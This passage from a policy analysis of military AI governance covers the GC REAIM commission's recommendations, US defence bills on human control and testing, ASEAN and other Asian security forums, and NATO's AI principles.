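The most detailed list comes from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023 at the first REAIM summit on military AI. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) is the work of 17 commissioners and their chair, Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. The commissioners include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 update of Directive 3000.09. Their five core recommendations name no conventional weapon that states should ban. They ask states to:

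- base the development and use of military AI on international law and ethical principles;
- agree, in legally binding form, that people control the decision to use nuclear weapons;
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing;
- set up a permanent dialogue with companies and civil society, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting;
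- build an expert network that helps states acquire knowledge and skills.

The commissioners want a binding nuclear commitment but accept national policy declarations as one way to make it. This weakens the recommendation, because a later government can usually withdraw a declaration.

Most of the detail concerns national policies. The commissioners call their approach "responsibility by design", meaning that developers, lawyers and commanders deal with legal and ethical problems from the first plans onwards. They reason that an operator who receives a flawed system can do little about it. The Minab strike fits this reasoning, since the reported mistake had been in a database for years before the attack.

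The commission has close ties to governments. Dutch ministers wrote a foreword, and the defence ministries of six countries, including Britain, Kenya and Singapore, commented on drafts. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, a serving army officer, joined the expert group, and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) welcomed this as "a seat at the table" for the army. These ties probably make the commission's advice easier for ministries to accept. They may also help explain why so many of the recommendations apply only "as appropriate".

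### Ranking the risks

The commissioners divided military work into 12 activities. For each, they asked how far the use of AI differs from civilian uses, whether a failure can kill people or wreck a mission, how much the system depends on machine learning, and whether its errors can spread to other systems.

| Activity | Specific to the military | Involves safety-critical systems | Role of machine learning | Risk of spreading errors |
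|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel and legal work | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Command and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Weapons and platforms | High | High | High | High |

The priorities were intelligence, command, weapons and cyber operations. Medical software can kill a patient, but it ranked lower because civilian hospitals use much the same tools.

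The ratings are the commissioners' collective judgement, with no formula for weighing one column against another. The column on machine learning is the most debatable. The commissioners included it because machine-learned programs are less predictable than written rules, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 relied on conventional automation. The commissioners also ranked whole activities, so a program that transcribes radio messages falls into the same group as one that matches weapons to targets. A ministry would still have to assess each system separately, as the commissioners recommend.

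Even so, the ranking puts command software on the same level as weapons. That is a much broader scope than Directive 3000.09 has.

### Responsibility from design to disposal

The commissioners want every project to map who is responsible for what at each stage, a recommendation that draws on papers by Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore and Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law. One way to do this is with a RACI matrix, a management tool that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. HCSS, the research institute in The Hague that serves as the commission's secretariat, held a workshop on applying RACI matrices to military AI (HCSS, 2026).

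For a target database, for example, the matrix would make one analyst responsible for updating the entry for a site and one named officer accountable for its accuracy. Lawyers would have to advise on doubtful sites, and strike planners would have to be told of every change. A matrix would not have linked the two separate systems involved at Minab, but it might have shown that nobody had the job of passing the analyst's note to the planners.

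The project would also keep an audit trail of training data, model settings, software patches, outputs and the points at which people intervened. The commissioners want developers to look for bias in the data during design, a recommendation based partly on research by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Raska's paper also informs their advice to protect data against enemy manipulation. At the end of a system's life, the military would have to erase its data and decide which parts it could reuse.

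One proposed design feature is the "defeater", a signal that gives an operator a reason to doubt the software, such as a warning that the latest image of a building is several years old. Another would flag morally hard choices and leave them to a person. The commissioners present these techniques as promising, but nobody appears to have tested them on targeting staff under pressure.

The commissioners warn against treating software as a commander's subordinate. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. Software cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to find the wrongdoing in a human decision, such as using a program that had failed its tests. International law does not make companies directly liable, which is one reason the commissioners want duties written into national policies and contracts.

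### Spending on data, people and tests

Ukraine's publicly funded data platforms give developers millions of labelled frames that they could hardly collect themselves. American advocates worry more about staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the House draft of the 2027 defence bill lacked strong policies for attracting AI talent and clear standards for testing advanced systems.

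Congress can also adopt a measure without paying for it. The annual defence policy act (NDAA) for 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to follow progress towards much more general AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the committee received no dedicated staff or budget, and that its busy members might delegate the work to people with less power. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* counts the committee as a success, along with a team that will assess AI models. ARI is not a neutral judge of the result, because it says it helped keep the assessment team in the final text.

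GC REAIM wants states to invest in testing until decision-makers can trust an AI system as much as a comparable one without AI. That could take many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100 targets, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake. Doing this in clear weather, in rain, at dusk and under jamming takes about 1,200 trials. If every trial destroys a $1,000 drone, the tests cost $1.2 million, a small sum next to a $100 million order. But if the software changes every three weeks, repeating the tests each time costs about $20 million a year. Testing on recorded video would be far cheaper, although it can't show everything that happens in flight.

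Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for CSIS proposes a way round this problem. Senior reviewers would approve the procedure for collecting new data and testing each update, and would list in advance the new features that require another full review. Car regulators treat software updates similarly. An engineer could then retrain a drone to recognise tanks in snow without going back to the Pentagon's leaders, but would need their approval to add people as a target type. The weakness is that the developers would run most of the tests between reviews, so an independent office would at least have to keep a set of test images that the developers had never seen.

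### Contracts and named officers

GC REAIM argues that legal reviews of weapons may be insufficient now that companies develop so much of the technology. Before awarding a contract, states could require a company to show how it will reduce the risks. The model is Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, which generally applies outside the military. It places automated systems at one of four impact levels, requires more safeguards at the higher levels and makes the results public. A defence ministry could publish the level of a secret system without revealing its design. However, the extra paperwork might deter the small firms that ministries want to attract.

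Reviewers also need access to what the state has bought. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that both the House and Senate drafts would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts, though the Senate's version is narrower. These rights generally let the government use and modify technical data for its own purposes. The provision appears alongside proposals on the military's right to repair its equipment, but it might also help independent testers get information that a supplier would rather not share.

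Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force with AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The Pentagon would have to record how it selected targets, and staff could report misuse anonymously. Britain's senior officers for responsible AI have a more limited role, overseeing policy within their organisations rather than answering for each attack.

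Naming a commander would make it easier to establish responsibility afterwards, but it might not prevent many mistakes. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that nominal human control is a weak safeguard because people rely too heavily on AI. A commander who signs off on 1,000 targets a day depends on information from his staff and the software. The anonymous channel could do more good, since an analyst who notices a recurring error could report it there.

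### Reporting failures

GC REAIM recommends that armed forces record malfunctions, odd behaviour and enemy interference as they happen, and that states maintain an international repository of incidents. The first proposal is much more likely to succeed because an army gains from learning about its own failures, and the Senate committee's text includes a repository for this purpose. A state that reported incidents to an international repository would be telling its enemies how to fool its weapons.

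States could disclose what kind of failure occurred without giving the details, for example that image-recognition software performed badly after heavy snow. Even that might be too much to disclose in wartime. The civilian AI Incident Database, which GC REAIM mentions as a precedent, does not have this problem because much of its material is already public.

### A minimum time to decide

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum "decision window" for autonomous lethal attacks. If the law required 60 seconds in which a person could stop the attack, a drone targeting a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would have to follow it for a kilometre. The drone would also need a working radio link, so the rule would in practice keep jammed drones from choosing people or vehicles to attack, which may be what supporters want. But the same rule would take up 60 of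 the 80 seconds a ship might have to stop a missile, so Congress would have to write an exemption for defence against objects.

Even with a guaranteed window, an operator may not pay attention, or may spend 60 seconds looking at a picture that shows too little. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many operators would still follow the software. The proposal would work best alongside a rule on what the screen must show.

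Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further and bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

### Agreements with rivals

GC REAIM also wants a legally binding agreement to prevent incidents with military AI. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents. The commissioners credit it with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes. They think it worked because it dealt with one narrow path to a war that neither side wanted.

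Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed an agreement of this kind for autonomous systems in a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute. Such an agreement might require uncrewed boats to keep a minimum distance from warships and governments to report a runaway drone at once. The comparison with 1972 is imperfect because a captain can see another ship change course but can't see why a drone did, and a government could pass off a deliberate provocation as a software fault.

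The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) supports this kind of contact. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* argues that international engagement can build trust and mutual understanding. UNIDIR's support is not fully independent of GC REAIM's. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR belonged to the commission's expert group, and South Korea and Spain, which hosted REAIM summits, paid for her later study, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Microsoft and several European governments support the UNIDIR programme that carried it out.

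*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from CIGI, a Canadian institute that worked with the commission, is more pessimistic. It describes China's position as ambiguous and China's military as racing to automate nearly every aspect of warfare. That is a serious obstacle to a ban, but a smaller one to an agreement on incidents, which would govern how machines behave near each other and leave each side free to build them.

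### Which measures states have adopted

| Measure | Main backers | Evidence that it works | Main cost | Adopted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing and talent | ARI | Better drone results in Ukraine, often from interested sources | Billions for computing, much less for staff | Ukraine's data platforms; an unfunded American steering committee |
| More testing | GC REAIM, ARI, CSIS | Tests have exposed faults, such as Maven's in bad weather | Cheap on video, expensive in flight | American team to assess models, but a smaller independent test office |
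| Risk checks in procurement | GC REAIM | Civilian practice, with no military results | Slower contracts | Canada for civilian systems; Japan reviews weapon concepts early |
| Responsible officer | GC REAIM, Schiff | None from a direct test | Senior officers' time | Britain, for policy oversight |
| Incident reports | GC REAIM, Senate committee | Plausible, but untested for military AI | Staff time and some secrecy | American proposal only |
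| Limits on use | ARI, Slotkin | Hard limits don't depend on attention | Missed targets | Some national limits; American policy on nuclear weapons |
| Agreements with rivals | GC REAIM, CNAS | Cold War experience at sea | Little money | The Lima statement on nuclear weapons |

According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, Congress declared in the 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This is close to what GC REAIM wanted, but it is a statement of policy and applies only to the United States.

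HCSS points out that more than 40 states signed a document at the 2026 REAIM summit that refers to the commission's report. The reference does not commit them to any of the report's recommendations. The commissioners also drew on national policy. They cite Britain's JSP 936 as guidance on audit trails, so Britain can follow that advice by following its own rules.

### Faster fielding or stricter gates

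Nearly all the Americans in this debate want the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of Senator Slotkin's bill from her office, begins by calling for the military to field AI "at speed and at scale". ARI also wants the Pentagon to be ambitious. They disagree with the government about what should happen when a system is urgently wanted but its tests or safeguards are not ready.

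Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has argued for faster approval. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he mentions autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. These examples support his case because the first targets mines rather than people and the second leaves no time for anyone to deliberate, but they have little bearing on a drone that searches a road for lorries. Michael also thinks policy should reflect different levels of risk, so he and GC REAIM agree on the principle but would probably differ over which systems belong in the strictest group.

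It is hard to tell whether the existing approval requirements are too strict. In 2022 Allen reported that no Pentagon organisation had tried to take a weapon through the senior review for autonomous systems, which he took as evidence that the review was rigorous. A critic could argue that teams abandoned good proposals before submitting them. The Pentagon could help settle this by publishing how many proposals teams have since submitted, changed or dropped.

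Supporters of faster fielding also need more evidence. GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets in war reduces harm to civilians. If a program's main justification is that it will spare civilians, the decision to field it should depend partly on a test of that claim.

### Law or internal policy

In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), Allison McManus argues that Congress should use the 2027 defence bill to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Her institute is close to the Democrats, but the Republican-led Senate committee had already accepted many such rules. The House had not done so, and ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* notes that the House draft updated Pentagon policies without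 strengthening human control of autonomous weapons.

Others would rather keep the rules in a directive and revise it often. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's university, calls Directive 3000.09 good but insufficient and proposes reviewing it every two to three years. Trump has since ordered annual reviews.

Frequent review suits a fast-moving technology, but it can weaken a safeguard as easily as strengthen it, and outsiders may not learn of the change until much later. A law is harder to reverse, but that also makes it harder to correct. If a law fixed the length of ARI's decision window, for example, a number of seconds that made sense in 2026 might be wrong for the weapons of 2029. Congress could instead require a window for each type of weapon and let the Pentagon set and publish its length.

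GC REAIM asks every state to publish a national strategy and offers several international options, from a code of conduct to a framework convention, without choosing between law and policy. Almost any government can therefore use the advice, but a government that dislikes binding rules can also say it follows the advice.

### Weapons alone, or the software above them

Researchers from different institutes agree that rules that cover only weapons leave out too much. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways criticise the Pentagon's directive for this limit, because software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action can introduce errors and raise the risk of escalation. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, draws a similar lesson from the Iran war in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air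 & Space Forces Magazine). He reads the proposals in Congress as requiring governance of the software used to plan strikes. SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun also examined autonomous weapons and decision support side by side in 2025.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the boldest proposal, which is to treat the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system. As Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) explains, they argue that the directive covers what the munition does but not the program that combines sensor data, assigns targets and orders attacks across hundreds of platforms. Tan, by contrast, would update the existing definitions without overhauling them.

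The change might achieve less than its supporters expect. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it only suggests or ranks targets for a person to select, because it counts as semi-autonomous. If the Pentagon classed Maven as a weapon system, it would need a legal review and realistic tests, but it could probably skip review by the three senior officials as long as people approved its targets. To close that gap, the Pentagon would have to change the exemption as well as the definition. It could, for instance, require senior review once a program proposes more targets in a day than its staff can examine.

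## How do Asian security forums influence national priorities?

Asia's security forums bring together the ministers and officers who could act on think tanks' advice, but no forum can order a state to adopt a rule. Member states can use the forums to agree on shared wording, exchange policies, train officials, run joint exercises and keep talking to rivals.

Wording agreed at a forum can give an official something to cite at home when a colleague proposes a weapon with no off-switch. If a navy explains that its uncrewed patrol boats swerve automatically to avoid collisions, its neighbours are less likely to mistake a swerve for an attack. Training matters most in ministries where nobody has tested a recognition program, and exercises let officers see software fail before a crisis. But officials still have to make changes at home, and the forums cannot ensure that they do.

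ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian states, runs the first three forums in this table.

| Forum | Convener | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) | ASEAN's chair, which changes every year | Defence ministers of the members | Joint statements, training, exercises |
| ADMM-Plus | The same chair | The same ministers, with Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States | Joint statements, expert groups, exercises |
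| ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) | The same chair | 28 participants, including North Korea and the European Union, mainly through foreign ministers | Plans, workshops, a yearly security outlook |
| Shangri-La Dialogue | IISS, a London research institute, in Singapore | Ministers, officers and experts from about 45 countries | Speeches and private meetings |
| Xiangshan Forum | Two institutes close to China's armed forces, in Beijing | Ministers, officers and scholars | Speeches and private meetings |

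### What the defence ministers promised in 2025

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted the joint statement *Cooperation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in the Defence Sector* (2025) in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February. They committed to promoting responsible use of AI and to ensuring that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". They also recognised a need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force".

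The words about human judgement carry less weight than they seem to because they are in the preamble, not among the commitments. The ministers set no minimum level of human control, did not define an autonomous weapon and ruled nothing out. A commander could launch the searching drone described earlier without breaking any of the commitments, as long as someone remained responsible for it. However, the statement has a broader scope than the Pentagon's directive because it covers AI throughout the defence sector, including software that recommends targets.

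The ASEAN ministers took most of their wording from existing global language, which may have made the regional text easier for cautious governments to accept. States at the Geneva talks had agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, and the ministers cited a resolution on military AI that the UN General Assembly had adopted two months earlier.

The ministers gave the follow-up work to existing bodies: a network of cyber defence units, a cybersecurity centre that Singapore launched in 2023, and the ADMM-Plus expert group on cybersecurity. They encouraged other expert groups to take up AI "where appropriate". They set no deadline, budget or reporting requirement.

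Using existing bodies saves money, but it also affects which problems get attention. Malware analysts know how an enemy might corrupt a targeting program, but they may not know how to test whether the program can distinguish a fishing boat from a patrol boat, or how long an officer needs to check its output.

Some later cooperation has concerned disaster relief. In November 2025, ASEAN's army chiefs endorsed AI as a way to make relief faster and more accurate, according to Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF, 2025). They tied this to a 2026 field exercise that was to bring three ADMM-Plus expert groups together for the first time. Disaster relief is easy to agree on, and it is useful practice because a program that finds flood survivors from the air has much in common with one that finds soldiers. Officers can learn from such an exercise how badly image recognition works in rain, but not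 when to refuse a strike.

### The code that ministers have not adopted

In August 2025, defence institutes from nine ASEAN countries met in Pattaya, Thailand, to discuss what should follow the Penang statement. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II" because the participants speak as experts and don't negotiate for their governments. Many in Pattaya still had close ties to government, as eight of the 12 national presenters held military rank. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2025), the report of the institutes' network, NADI, recommends a code of responsible military AI, a long-term roadmap and possibly a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats.

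The participants arrived with different views on how strict a code should be. A speaker from Indonesia's defence university wanted a binding document with limits on operations. The head of a Malaysian defence institute proposed common guidelines first and binding policies later. Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman of RSIS in Singapore wanted existing bodies to monitor the risks and armed forces to try AI in non-combat exercises, which might lead to confidence-building measures. He did not propose a code. The final recommendations do not describe the code as binding.

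Another Malaysian speaker, from the National Defence University, opposed creating a new body for AI because it would duplicate the cyber defence network. He wanted that network to write the region's AI ethics and research guidelines and to coordinate offensive operations. It would be awkward for the same body to draft the restraints and organise the attacks.

The institutes send their reports to ministers through senior defence officials, who assessed the network's work again in August 2026, as Việt Nam News' *ASEAN strengthens defence ties, proactively deals with security challenges* (2026) reports. When the ministers met in Cebu, in the Philippines, on 28 October, they approved five initiatives. Báo Mới's *Hội nghị ADMM-20* (2026) lists them:

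- an exchange programme for young leaders;
- closer links between the ADMM-Plus and the Regional Forum's defence dialogue;
- a workshop on chemical, biological and radiological threats;
- a guide to the meetings' own practices and protocol;
- a workshop on maritime security and emerging technologies.

None of these is a code for AI, but the maritime workshop could well cover AI, since uncrewed boats are an obvious subject. The Philippines and India will host the workshop in 2027, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN defense talks yield new initiatives, security agreements* (2026).

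The Philippines had planned to do more on AI. The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the country's defence department had named AI among the key areas for its year as chair. But by October 2026, Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro's priorities were unity within ASEAN, practical cooperation on matters such as maritime security and undersea infrastructure, and food and energy supplies. SunStar's *Asean defense ministers in Cebu for security talks* (2026) attributes the concern about food and energy to wars outside the region that had disrupted supply chains, and to the threat of an unusually strong El Niño. Military AI had to compete with these concerns for attention during the Philippines' single year as chair.

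### The wider meeting and the ASEAN Regional Forum

The ADMM-Plus has included the United States, China, Russia and India alongside ASEAN members since 2010. Its practical work covers seven fields: counter-terrorism, maritime security, disaster relief, peacekeeping, military medicine, mine clearance and cybersecurity (Hindustan Times, *India's defence diplomacy at ADMM-Plus*, 2026). AI has no group of its own, so work on it depends on the interest of the groups in these fields. At the 2025 meetings in Kuala Lumpur, delegates explored cooperation on AI, cyber defence and disaster response, according to CNA's *ASEAN reaffirms unity and defence cooperation amid regional tensions*. The ADMM-Plus joint statement in Cebu in 2026 was about youth, peace and security.

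Cebu also showed that attending the same meeting can achieve little. China sent Senior Captain Yang Lei, its defence attaché in Manila. He was the lowest-ranking representative Beijing had ever sent, according to Chinese state media cited in Daily Tribune's *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (2026). An attaché can report home, but he is in no position to discuss what China's armed forces would accept on autonomy. China accused the Philippines of obstructing its participation and claimed that most ASEAN members disapproved. Teodoro answered that no member had complained to him, according to ABC Color's *La ASEAN acuerda cinco iniciativas de defensa en medio de las* (2026). Pete Hegseth held separate meetings with counterparts from eight countries.

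The ASEAN Regional Forum has the widest membership of the three but has produced the least on AI. In July 2026, its foreign ministers adopted a plan for the next ten years, the *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026), which has one line on military AI. In that line, the ministers promise to promote cooperation in "addressing issues" of emerging technologies, including AI in the military domain and the lethal autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva. The line does not mention human responsibility or control. The ministers also promise in the plan to develop action lines that are "specific, actionable and measurable", but this line does not meet that standard. Participation is voluntary, and the first full review is due in 2031.

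An official who wants to organise a workshop can at least cite the plan's line on AI, because proposals now have to name the part of the plan they support, but it is unclear whether anyone will. The chair's statement (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2026) lists 18 meetings and activities held in the year to July, on subjects from ferry safety to peace in outer space. None of their titles mentions military AI, and the statement mentions AI only as a problem for the security of information technology. Still, if a forum that includes both Koreas, India and Pakistan can hold a workshop on outer space, it could presumably hold one on uncrewed ships.

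The plan also encourages the forum's disarmament officials to use the work of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of national committees of scholars and officials founded in 1993. CSCAP's participants attend in a private capacity, so an American and a Chinese specialist could draft a rule on how far uncrewed boats should stay from warships and later say that it was not their governments' idea. This freedom is the main advantage of expert dialogues over the ministers' meetings, but governments can ignore what the experts produce, as ASEAN's ministers have so far done with the Pattaya code.

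### Shangri-La and Xiangshan

The Shangri-La Dialogue does not negotiate a text, so ministers can speak more freely there than in Cebu. AI has been on its programme since at least 2018, when the organisers added a special session on AI and cyberwarfare, according to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. Mothership (2026), a Singapore news site, reported that at the dialogue in late May 2026 AI preoccupied participants at every session, starting with the keynote speech by To Lam, Vietnam's president. At a panel on strategic stability, senior officers warned that AI was leaving people too little time to decide, and cited Ukraine and the Iran war (The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*).

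Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, made the clearest proposal. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) called for "coalitions of the able and willing" that would work alongside institutions such as ASEAN to build trust in AI and other new fields. "We cannot be held hostage by the lowest common denominator," he said. He also described a "regulation paradox", in which governments that regulate a technology too early may stifle it, while those that wait may find bad habits too entrenched to change. He argued that no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapon.

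His model was a set of principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, which Singapore had launched the day before with 17 countries from Europe, the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Oceania. Singapore had first worked on the subject inside ASEAN, where it co-sponsored a paper in 2025 with Brunei and Thailand, and then went outside ASEAN to recruit like-minded states. This gave Singapore speed and a choice of partners, but the principles are still not legally binding.

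The same approach could produce a text on military AI within months. The text would probably be more precise than the Penang statement, because the states most likely to object would not have to sign it. But it would not cover those states, and a rule about uncrewed boats in the South China Sea would be of limited use without China.

China's Xiangshan forum began as a meeting of scholars in 2006 and now attracts defence ministers from many countries. The Chinese hosts choose the theme and give the opening speech, so they can present proposals, such as their call for human control of weapons, to governments that want neither an American nor a Chinese bloc. In the September 2025 opening speech, Defence Minister Dong Jun spoke mainly about the world order and Taiwan. AI was a larger subject that month at South Korea's Seoul Defense Dialogue, which held a plenary session on AI and security. Zaqy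 Mohamad spoke for Singapore (*Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, 2025).

The two biggest forums, Shangri-La and Xiangshan, increasingly have separate audiences at the most senior level. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, stayed away from Shangri-La in 2025 and 2026, and Beijing sent military experts and scholars instead, according to eNCA's *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia*. Washington has generally sent officials well below ministerial rank to Xiangshan. Southeast Asian ministers can attend both forums and carry messages between Washington and Beijing, but they can't make commitments for either.

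Companies that sell military AI also help pay for the Shangri-La Dialogue, where ministers may discuss limits on the technology, though sponsors don't write the ministers' speeches. Helsing, a German military AI firm, was a sponsor in 2026, and Palantir, which makes Maven, was one in 2024 and 2025.

### Did national policy follow the forums?

One way to test a forum's influence is to compare the dates of national rules and regional texts. A state that wrote its rules first cannot have taken them from the regional text. The test is imperfect because the same officials often draft both, and because a forum may help sustain a policy it did not create.

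Influence seems to have run mostly from Singapore to the ASEAN forum. Singapore's defence ministry announced in 2021 that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust, almost four years before the Penang statement. It then worked with the Netherlands and South Korea on the REAIM summits. Within ASEAN, the ministers gave part of the AI work to the cybersecurity centre that Singapore had set up.

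The Philippines also had a position before 2025, which was much stricter than ASEAN's. It was among the states that proposed a draft treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2022, and it hosted a regional conference on them in Manila in December 2023. The Penang text reflected none of that strictness, and the Philippines did not secure a code during its own year as chair.

Philippine diplomats and officers seem to be working on different problems. The diplomats want to ban or restrict certain weapons. In Pattaya, the officers and researchers were mainly interested, in practical terms, in using AI to monitor the sea, where Chinese and Philippine ships regularly confront each other. Captain James Ramon of the armed forces' strategy office suggested adapting ASEAN's civilian guide to AI ethics for defence, in line with NATO standards and the European Union's AI Act. The Philippine defence department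 does not appear to have published rules that connect weapons restrictions with maritime surveillance, such as who must check a target flagged by a surveillance program.

Malaysia is the most likely example of a country that follows the forum. It chaired ASEAN in 2025 and hosted the meeting that adopted the Penang statement, and its defence institute wanted guidelines that started from ASEAN's civilian guide. However, Malaysia's defence ministry does not appear to have published principles like Singapore's. If it publishes them, they may well repeat the Penang statement's wording. The forum would then have influenced the text, but it might still have little effect on which weapons Malaysia buys or how it uses them.

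None of the three cases shows the statement changing a national rule. Less than two years have passed, however, and the statement may have more influence in states that have no policy of their own, since they have more use for a regional one. At Pattaya, the speaker from Laos treated the Penang statement as the basis for future ethical guidelines. A researcher from Brunei's defence institute told the meeting that the statement underscored "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a phrase it does not contain. If Brunei's officials read it the same way, they could adopt a stricter rule than the one ASEAN's ministers agreed on, and others in the region would have little reason to correct them.

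### Consensus, money and missiles

The need for consensus explains much of the vague language. Ignacio Madriaga, who chaired the senior officials' talks for the ADMM-Plus in August 2026, asked delegations to show flexibility "to meet in the middle" (Daily Tribune's *Philippines urges openness, consensus at ASEAN defense meeting* (2026)). With 19 states involved, they tend to agree only on what the most reluctant one can accept. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar told the Pattaya meeting that consensus preserves trust but can slow the adoption of strong policies on AI. His own army is fighting a civil war in a country where the Regional Forum has denounced continuing violence against civilians, yet it has the same say as everyone else over what ASEAN's defence ministers declare about responsible force.

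ASEAN members' defence budgets also differ greatly. Singapore budgeted S$23.4 billion for fiscal 2025, roughly US$18 billion. Malaysia, with a much larger population, planned to spend US$5 billion in 2026. Laos and Timor-Leste, the newest member, have only a small fraction of that. A small ministry that bought a recognition system could hardly afford to test it thoroughly in flight.

Shared testing would therefore be one of the most useful things ASEAN could organise. Members could pool images of the region's fishing boats, ferries and coastguard ships, and use them to test maritime systems before any member bought one. An Indonesian speaker at Pattaya proposed shared data platforms, though for fields such as disaster relief and border management. Maritime images would be harder to share, because several members have overlapping claims in the South China Sea and a picture can reveal where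 a patrol was and how well its cameras work.

American plans may affect Southeast Asian forces sooner than any code of conduct does. In Cebu, Hegseth proposed a US-ASEAN framework for defence cooperation, with work to start in 2027. He wanted it to cover maritime surveillance, naval cooperation and "interoperability", the ability of forces to work together (Arab News' *Hegseth pushes for US-ASEAN defense framework at Philippines summit* (2026)). Washington has not published details, and nothing yet indicates that the framework will mention AI. But forces that share maritime surveillance need compatible data and software. If American systems supply them, the equipment could come with settings that already determine what the software flags and at what confidence level.

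Singapore will steer talks on the proposed US-ASEAN defence framework as ASEAN's chair and has promised to keep working with other partners. Thailand welcomed the proposal but warned that it should not worsen strategic competition, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (2026). China could reasonably suspect that a shared surveillance network would be used to watch its ships. A government that wants good relations with both powers may prefer to leave military AI off the agenda of every meeting that includes them.

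States buy their weapons outside the forums. The contract and the supplier's export licence determine whether a missile or drone has an autonomous mode, whether the buyer can inspect the software, and who updates it. In 2026, Norway cancelled an export licence for missiles that Malaysia was due to receive. The Norwegian defence minister apologised to his Malaysian counterpart during the Shangri-La Dialogue. Norway takes part in neither the ADMM-Plus nor the Regional Forum, yet it could decide which missiles Malaysia would have. A supplier with that power could also insist on a human check before each launch.

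## How do NATO, the EU and African and Latin American bodies influence their members?

Unlike ASEAN's forums, NATO and the European Union can influence what their members buy. NATO sets targets for each ally's forces and standards that let allied equipment work together. The EU funds weapons research and lends its members money for weapons, so it can attach conditions to that money. African and Latin American organisations have no comparable budgets, and mainly help governments agree on diplomatic positions. Their positions on autonomous weapons have been much stricter than NATO's.

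### NATO's six principles

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in its 2021 strategy. They apply to every kind of AI that the allies develop or consider deploying:

- lawfulness, under national and international law;
- responsibility and accountability, with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility;
- explainability and traceability, so that people can understand a system and review its sources and methods;
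- reliability, which means a well-defined use and testing for that use throughout the system's life;
- governability, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways;
- bias mitigation, in both software and data.

Much of this wording closely follows principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so the alliance's largest member influenced NATO's own principles. NATO's principles do not override national commitments, so allies that already had their own could keep them. The principles also cover software that recommends targets, such as Palantir's Maven, which NATO uses, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

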